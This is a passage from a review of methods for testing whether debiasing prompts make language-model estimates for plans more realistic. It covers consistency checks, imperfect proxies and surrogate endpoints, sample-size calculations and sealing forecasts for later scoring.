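The check on conditional probabilities was the best single predictor of accuracy. It uses the same rule as the stricter check on the ten-step plan. The check on opposites, which OptimismBench relies on, was not reliably related to accuracy. On the news questions, forecasters whose probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to closer to 100% were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

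Some of the correlation reflects general ability, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. The models' error rates on a standard exam of academic knowledge also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on questions from news. The aggregate consistency measures correlated more strongly with Brier scores than the exam did, but there were so few forecasters that this advantage may not hold for other models.

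Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a stronger relation in newer models. They asked 15 models for the probability that a share's next-day return would fall in various ranges, and measured inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. A bettor who buys bets on the two parts and sells a bet on the whole makes 3.34 cents per dollar of payout whatever the share does, or about 1.1 cents per dollar when spread over the three bets.

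The models' ranking by this profit closely matched their ranking by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so large differences in consistency went with small differences in accuracy. Some models' training data may also have included the returns, which would have improved their accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherent forecasts can be inaccurate, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

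Simple checks may also be too easy to separate current models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of its models did very well on checks such as whether bitcoin is at least as likely to exceed $200,000 as $220,000. Models still fail some harder checks. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests of five models, at most 10% of answers rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone, but in 28% to 33% of comparisons on another set of English questions, the estimate did not move in the right direction when the evidence for an outcome was stronger. An evaluator could apply this second test to a plan by adding one favourable fact at a time, such as a finished prototype and then a signed customer, and checking whether the estimated chance of success rises.

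These correlations don't show whether a debiasing prompt works, because they compare different models. A more capable model may be both consistent and accurate because it understands the question better, whereas a prompt could make a model more consistent without improving its understanding.

### Does enforcing consistency improve accuracy?

Removing a contradiction brings one small, guaranteed gain. Suppose a model gives a plan a 70% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, for a total of 110%. Lowering both by 5 points makes them consistent and improves their average Brier score by 0.05² = 0.0025, whether the plan succeeds or fails. But the new 65% estimate for success scores better than the original 70% only if the plan fails. If only 40% of such plans succeed, the new estimate is still 25 points too optimistic.

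Larger gains have been hard to get from consistency alone. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of serious contradictions between answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share between answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed. It became more consistent on the checks it was adjusted for, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

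Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. They gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it 1,587 ForecastBench questions, together with about six related questions for each. The answers were often far from consistent. For sets of outcomes of which exactly one had to happen, the probabilities typically missed a total of 100% by nearly 50 points. Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of revising the forecasts:

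| Revision | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of required totals |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model, rewarded for accuracy and consistency | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, rewarded for accuracy only | −9.7% | −52% |

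The trained model, which is smaller than GPT-5.1, reads GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for all the related questions and then revises the forecasts. It improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, or about 9%. A version trained without the consistency reward did equally well, so that reward didn't cause the improvement. Both versions were also rewarded for staying close to the original forecasts. GPT-5.1's reasoning mattered much more, since the gain fell to 2.7% without it. When GPT-5.1 made its own answers agree, the contradictions disappeared but the answers became less accurate.

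Training a model to forecast accurately can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on forecasting questions with known outcomes. The training reduced contradictions by 15% on the betting measure, although answers about opposites became less consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training for coherence itself, which requires no known outcomes. This could be useful for plan estimates, but a model could earn such a reward with estimates that are consistently too optimistic.

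### How prompts change consistency

Andrews and Sarkar also tested different prompts on GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of their 15 models. One version, which resembles an outside-view prompt, told the model to count how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range, start from those frequencies, and then adjust. This made its answers much less consistent. Giving the model the frequencies without the instruction made its answers slightly more consistent. Perhaps the model, when told to count, miscounted differently in different conversations. The researchers don't report whether either version improved accuracy, so an evaluator who relied on consistency would reject the instruction without knowing whether it made the answers more accurate.

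Adding "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% raised the guaranteed profit more than almost any other irrelevant note. Notes about fear and about having savings in the company also raised it. The guaranteed profit doesn't indicate whether the estimates went up or down, so these results don't show that the hopeful note made the forecasts more hopeful. An evaluator would have to compare the estimates with and without the note to test that.

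When the model received all 14 questions about a share in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared, because it could make its answers agree with each other. Likewise, if an evaluator asks for a plan's chances of success and failure in the same conversation, the two may add up to 100 only because the model subtracted the first from 100. Separate conversations are a harder test, but they add random variation, so the evaluator should ask each question several times and compare the averages.

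## Comparing debiasing methods with imperfect proxies

A company choosing between a premortem and an outside-view prompt only needs to know which one makes a model's estimates more realistic, not exactly how realistic each one makes them. A proxy can therefore be inaccurate for every method and still be useful, as long as it ranks the methods correctly.

### When a wrong proxy gives the right order

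A method's score on a proxy is its true score plus the proxy's error for that method. For two methods A and B,

gap on the proxy = true gap + (error for A − error for B)

If a proxy's error is the same for both methods, it cancels out in the comparison. Suppose the true Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.28 with a premortem and 0.24 with an outside-view prompt. A proxy that adds 0.05 to both gives 0.33 and 0.29, so the outside-view prompt still scores better. A proxy that adds 0.05 for the premortem and 0.10 for the outside-view prompt gives 0.33 and 0.34, so the premortem wrongly appears better.

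An imperfect proxy can still rank two debiasing methods correctly if its error is the same for both, or if the errors differ by less than the true gap between the methods, which is 0.04 here. But debiasing prompts often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, so even a small difference in the proxy's error could reverse their ranking.

A biased proxy favours whichever method shares its bias, and hiding the methods from a panel of experts doesn't necessarily prevent this. The five experts in the earlier example hadn't seen any model's figure, but their shared error still made an estimate of 14 weeks look better than a more accurate one of 19.

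In the study by Si and colleagues, effectiveness ratings fell by 1.8 points more for the AI ideas than for the human ones after researchers had carried out the ideas. If the later ratings are right, the early reviewers had ranked the wrong group higher. The human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the difference between the two falls is unlikely to be (p = 0.003). The study compared two kinds of author, not two prompts, but a prompt that changes how a plan reads could mislead reviewers in the same way.

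### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. A heart drug trial may take years to record enough deaths for a comparison, so researchers often measure an earlier outcome instead, called a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a measure counts as a surrogate only if comparing treatments on it is a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. In practice, patients with the same surrogate results must reach the true endpoint at the same rate, whichever treatment they received.

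For plans, the criterion would be that estimates with the same proxy score are equally realistic, whichever method produced them. If experts give 8 out of 10 both to schedules from a premortem and to schedules from an outside-view prompt, but the premortem schedules later miss by twice as much, the rating fails the criterion. This is stricter than requiring the proxy to rank the methods correctly, and nobody can check it without outcomes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trials, describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the main requirement of those criteria as a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

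The best-known failure concerns irregular heartbeats. Doctors knew that frequent extra beats after a heart attack were a risk factor for sudden death, but, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, they didn't know whether suppressing the beats with drugs would reduce the risk. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly gave them a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but still does harm.

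In a milder example from forecasting, models that forecast more consistently tend to be more accurate, yet telling GPT-5.1 to make its own answers agree made them less accurate. An evaluator who relied on that correlation would have adopted the instruction.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply surrogate endpoints to language models. They used a cheap automatic judge to score five versions of an assistant on 4,961 prompts, and a more expensive judge to label a small share of the answers. They used those labels to learn how to convert the first judge's scores to the second judge's scale, then checked whether the converted scores were right on average for each version. The conversion passed this check for three altered versions but failed it for a deliberately unhelpful one, which it overrated by 0.31. With the second judge labeling 5% of the answers, the method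 ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly.

The expensive judge was GPT-5, so the experiment shows that one model's scores can substitute for another's, but not that either model's scores match real outcomes. The check would suit plans well, but it requires outcomes for a few plans under every method, because a panel that judges plain estimates fairly may still overrate estimates from a premortem.

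### How each method could win falsely

An evaluator can often predict which method a proxy will favour by asking what each method changes besides realism. For each combination of method and proxy, the table lists the most likely way the method could change the proxy's score without making the plan more realistic. A dagger marks the entries where an experiment has shown this effect, at least with a closely related prompt. The other entries are inferred from how the proxy works.

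| Proxy | Reference class | Premortem | Success and failure asked together | General warning about optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project records | Model recalls how this project ended | Model recalls published reasons for the failure | No clear route | Lower figures win if the sample is full of famous failures |
| Resolved questions | Lower forecasts win if most answers are NO | Model recalls why the event didn't happen | Agreement improves the average score slightly | Lower forecasts win if most answers are NO |
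| Short agent tasks | Model learns the benchmark's usual success rate | Lower figures win because most tasks fail † | No clear route | Lower figures win because most tasks fail |
| Expert panel | Statistics look authoritative, even for a badly chosen class | A list of caveats looks thorough | Figures that add up look careful | Lower figures look realistic |
| Consistency checks | Any quoted rate makes the answers add up † | A lower chance of success reduces the total, however wrong it is | Model subtracts its first answer from 100 † | Lowering both answers reduces the total |

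The premortem is marked with a dagger based on Kaddour and colleagues' test of a similar bug-finding prompt. That prompt improved GPT's score almost entirely by lowering the model's estimates on tasks it mostly failed.

The evidence on quoted rates comes from the control items where Cho and Koshiyama stated the base rate. A reference-class prompt containing "30% of apps like this succeed" would probably also make the answers add up to 100, whether the true rate is 10% or 60%.

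The evidence for the third consistency entry is that contradictions almost disappeared when a model received all its questions about a share in one prompt.

The entries in the panel row are all based on reasoning. Landesberg and Narayan write that automatic judges often reward longer and more elaborate answers regardless of quality, which suggests that a premortem's list of risks would raise a plan's score. It is an open question whether people who have launched apps would also rate the plan higher, but an evaluator could easily test this by attaching the same list of risks to half of a set of identical schedules and checking whether the ratings rise.

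### Three methods, three proxies and no agreement

An invented example shows what an evaluator can conclude when proxies disagree. A company tests three prompts on past projects, on short agent tasks and with a panel of experts. The experts read the model's whole answer, including its reasons, and give their own probability of success, which replaces the outcome in the Brier score. Each figure is the improvement in Brier score over the plain estimates, shifted by a constant to the same average. Every figure has a standard error of 0.01.

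| Method | Past projects | Agent tasks | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Premortem | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| General warning | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The reference class and the premortem both average 0.03 across the columns. This tie is meaningless because the average weights false gains the same as real ones. Asking what could have produced each large number is more useful.

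The reference class shows its largest gain on past projects, where the prompt may have helped the model recall the outcomes. The company therefore tests it on projects that finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the gain falls to 0.02. This matches the gain on agent tasks, where no outcomes existed yet for the model to recall. The premortem shows its largest gain with the panel, whose members had just read its list of possible failures. When new experts see the plan without the model's answer, that gain falls to 0.01.

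The company can conclude that the reference class probably adds a little information, because two proxies with different weaknesses show about the same gain. It has no evidence that the general warning does more than subtracting a constant would.

The company can't conclude that the premortem is useless, because agent tasks contain few of the problems that a premortem might uncover, such as a founder who goes on holiday before approving the designs. It also can't conclude that the 0.02 would hold in a six-month project carried out by people. If the company had to choose a prompt today, the reference class would be the better choice, but the evidence for it is weak.

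Agreement between the proxies would have been weaker evidence if they had shared a weakness. For example, project records and resolved questions can both leak outcomes, so a prompt that improves the model's recall may score best on both even if it doesn't reduce optimism.

### A protocol

The following steps guard against the false wins in the table:

1. Fix the quantity and the executor. For example, ask for the median number of calendar weeks until a salon has taken a paid booking, with two founders and one developer doing the work.
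2. Give every method the same plans, in new conversations, and repeat each question several times. Don't let any method rewrite the plan.
3. Include the plain prompt, the plain estimates with a constant correction, and a second run of the plain prompt under a different label.
4. Choose at least two proxies with unlike weaknesses, such as agent tasks and an expert panel.
5. Before seeing any results, write down the smallest gain that matters and the result that would count against each method.
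6. Report the direction of the error, calibration and discrimination separately for each proxy.
7. Test the winner again with its likeliest false route closed.

The relabelled plain prompt in step 3 is a null test. Its true difference from the plain prompt is zero, so if the analysis often finds a significant one, the standard errors are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes Kaplan's design, which combines a null test with positive controls, changes known to have an effect. On past projects, an evaluator could make a positive control by moving each plain estimate a tenth of the way towards the outcome. By the formula that Zhang and Stadie use for leakage, this removes 19% of the squared error. If the analysis can't detect an improvement of that size, finding no significant improvement from a prompt doesn't establish that the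 prompt has failed.

Kaplan's design also fixes equivalence bounds in advance. If an evaluator decides that a gain below 0.01 doesn't matter, a confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.006 shows that the two methods are practically equivalent. An interval from −0.03 to 0.04 shows only that there were too few plans to tell. Neither difference is statistically significant, so reporting only significance would make the two results look the same.

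Step 5 needs a definite prediction, such as "the reference-class prompt fails if it doesn't beat the constant correction by at least 0.01 on projects that finished after the cutoff". Si and colleagues registered their hypotheses before their study. One hypothesis was that human and AI ideas would differ after execution, and they had to report that they couldn't confirm it, even though the fall in the AI ideas' ratings was a more striking result.

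### How many plans a comparison needs

The success rate f in a sample of N plans has a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/N). With 100 plans and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the 95% interval is about ±10 points. So if a model gives 100 plans an average 58% chance of success and 50 succeed, the model may not be optimistic. Halving the standard error takes four times as many plans. Discrimination is also hard to measure on samples of this size, as the wide AUROC intervals in the bug-finding experiment showed.

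Comparing two prompts on the same plans, which statisticians call pairing, gives much more precise results. With separate sets of plans, one prompt may happen to get more of the plans that succeed. With shared plans, both prompts face the same outcomes. For one plan with outcome o, the difference between the prompts' Brier scores is

(p₁ − o)² − (p₂ − o)² = (p₁ − p₂) × (p₁ + p₂ − 2o)

The closer the two estimates are, the less luck in the outcomes affects the difference between their scores. The table shows this for 100 plans, 60% of which are expected to succeed, when a prompt changes every estimate from 80% to a lower figure.

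| New estimate | Expected improvement | Standard error, separate plans | Standard error, same plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.005 |

The evaluator could clearly detect the smaller change with shared plans but not with separate ones. The evaluator needs about 190 shared plans, or about 470 separate plans for each prompt, to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger change at the usual 5% significance level. Real prompts change some estimates more than others, which adds noise, so the advantage of using shared plans is usually smaller than in the table.

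In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores that two models were tested on the same problems, their scores have to differ by about 11 percentage points for a significant result. Pairing their results on each problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Evaluators can also average a model's repeated estimates for a plan, but not the outcome, because the company launches its app only once.

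Si and colleagues argue that subtracting each idea's early rating from its later one removed the differences in quality between ideas, and so produced a clear result from 43 projects. But subtracting adds more noise than it removes when the ratings are only weakly correlated, as the early and late effectiveness ratings were. The change was probably significant because it was so large. The declines in the two groups' ratings differed by 1.8 points, while their final ratings differed by 0.7 points.

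Their study also shows that counting the same project several times can change whether a result is significant. The later ratings put human ideas significantly ahead of AI ideas for effectiveness when all 181 reviews were treated as independent, but not when each of the 43 projects had one average rating. The same problem arises when five milestones of one app, or ten rewordings of one question, are treated as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* addresses it by resampling whole questions instead of single rewordings, and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the scores, which would let readers check how much the pairing reduced the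 standard error.

### Sealing estimates now and scoring them later

The most reliable comparison uses no proxy. An evaluator collects estimates under every prompt before the outcomes are known, seals them, and scores them as the projects finish. To seal the file, the evaluator can publish its hash, a short string of characters computed from the contents. If anyone later changed a figure, the file would no longer match the hash. The file should also record the model version, the exact prompts, the executor, the definition of success and the date on which scoring ends.

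The people doing the work must not see the estimates, or they may treat them as deadlines. The evaluator has to keep abandoned projects in the count and treat unfinished ones as censored. If the prompts change only the estimates, the outcome of one finished project can be compared with the estimate from every prompt. If a prompt rewrites the plan, the evaluator has to choose at random which version the team carries out, and needs far more projects.

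Sealing also lets the evaluator test the proxies by collecting panel ratings, consistency scores and agent results at the start, then later checking which of them ranked the prompts correctly. With four prompts there are only six pairs to order, and guessing would get three right on average. The evaluator would therefore learn little about a proxy from one such study, but could learn a good deal from several studies on different kinds of project.

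Nobody appears to have published a study that recorded a model's estimates for its own plans under several debiasing prompts, then checked them against the results. The nearest is an experiment by Si and colleagues, which randomly assigned AI and human proposals to researchers, who carried them out with few changes. But reviewers, not the model, scored the proposals before execution, and the study didn't compare debiasing prompts. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each project cost about $2,700, or roughly $114,000 for all 43, not counting computing and reviews.

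Of the 66 researchers who began, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. Si and colleagues were measuring the quality of the ideas, so they could leave these researchers out. In a test of plan estimates, the 23 unfinished projects would count as outcomes. A model that gave each project a 95% chance of completion within the three months allowed would have been far too optimistic, even if every idea was sound.

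Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 forecasting questions that resolve in 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Anyone can record a model's answers now and score them in 2028, but the questions are about public events, not plans.

A sealed study could take only a few months. A software firm that starts 20 jobs a week, each lasting two or three weeks, could ask a model to plan each job and estimate its duration under four prompts before work begins. After ten weeks it would have 200 shared plans, about the number needed for the larger change in the table, and most of the outcomes would arrive within another month. The firm would learn about two-week jobs, which include real colleagues, holidays and waiting for approval, but not about a product launch. If it kept the records unpublished, it could also use them to backtest later models, because their training data could not contain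 the results.
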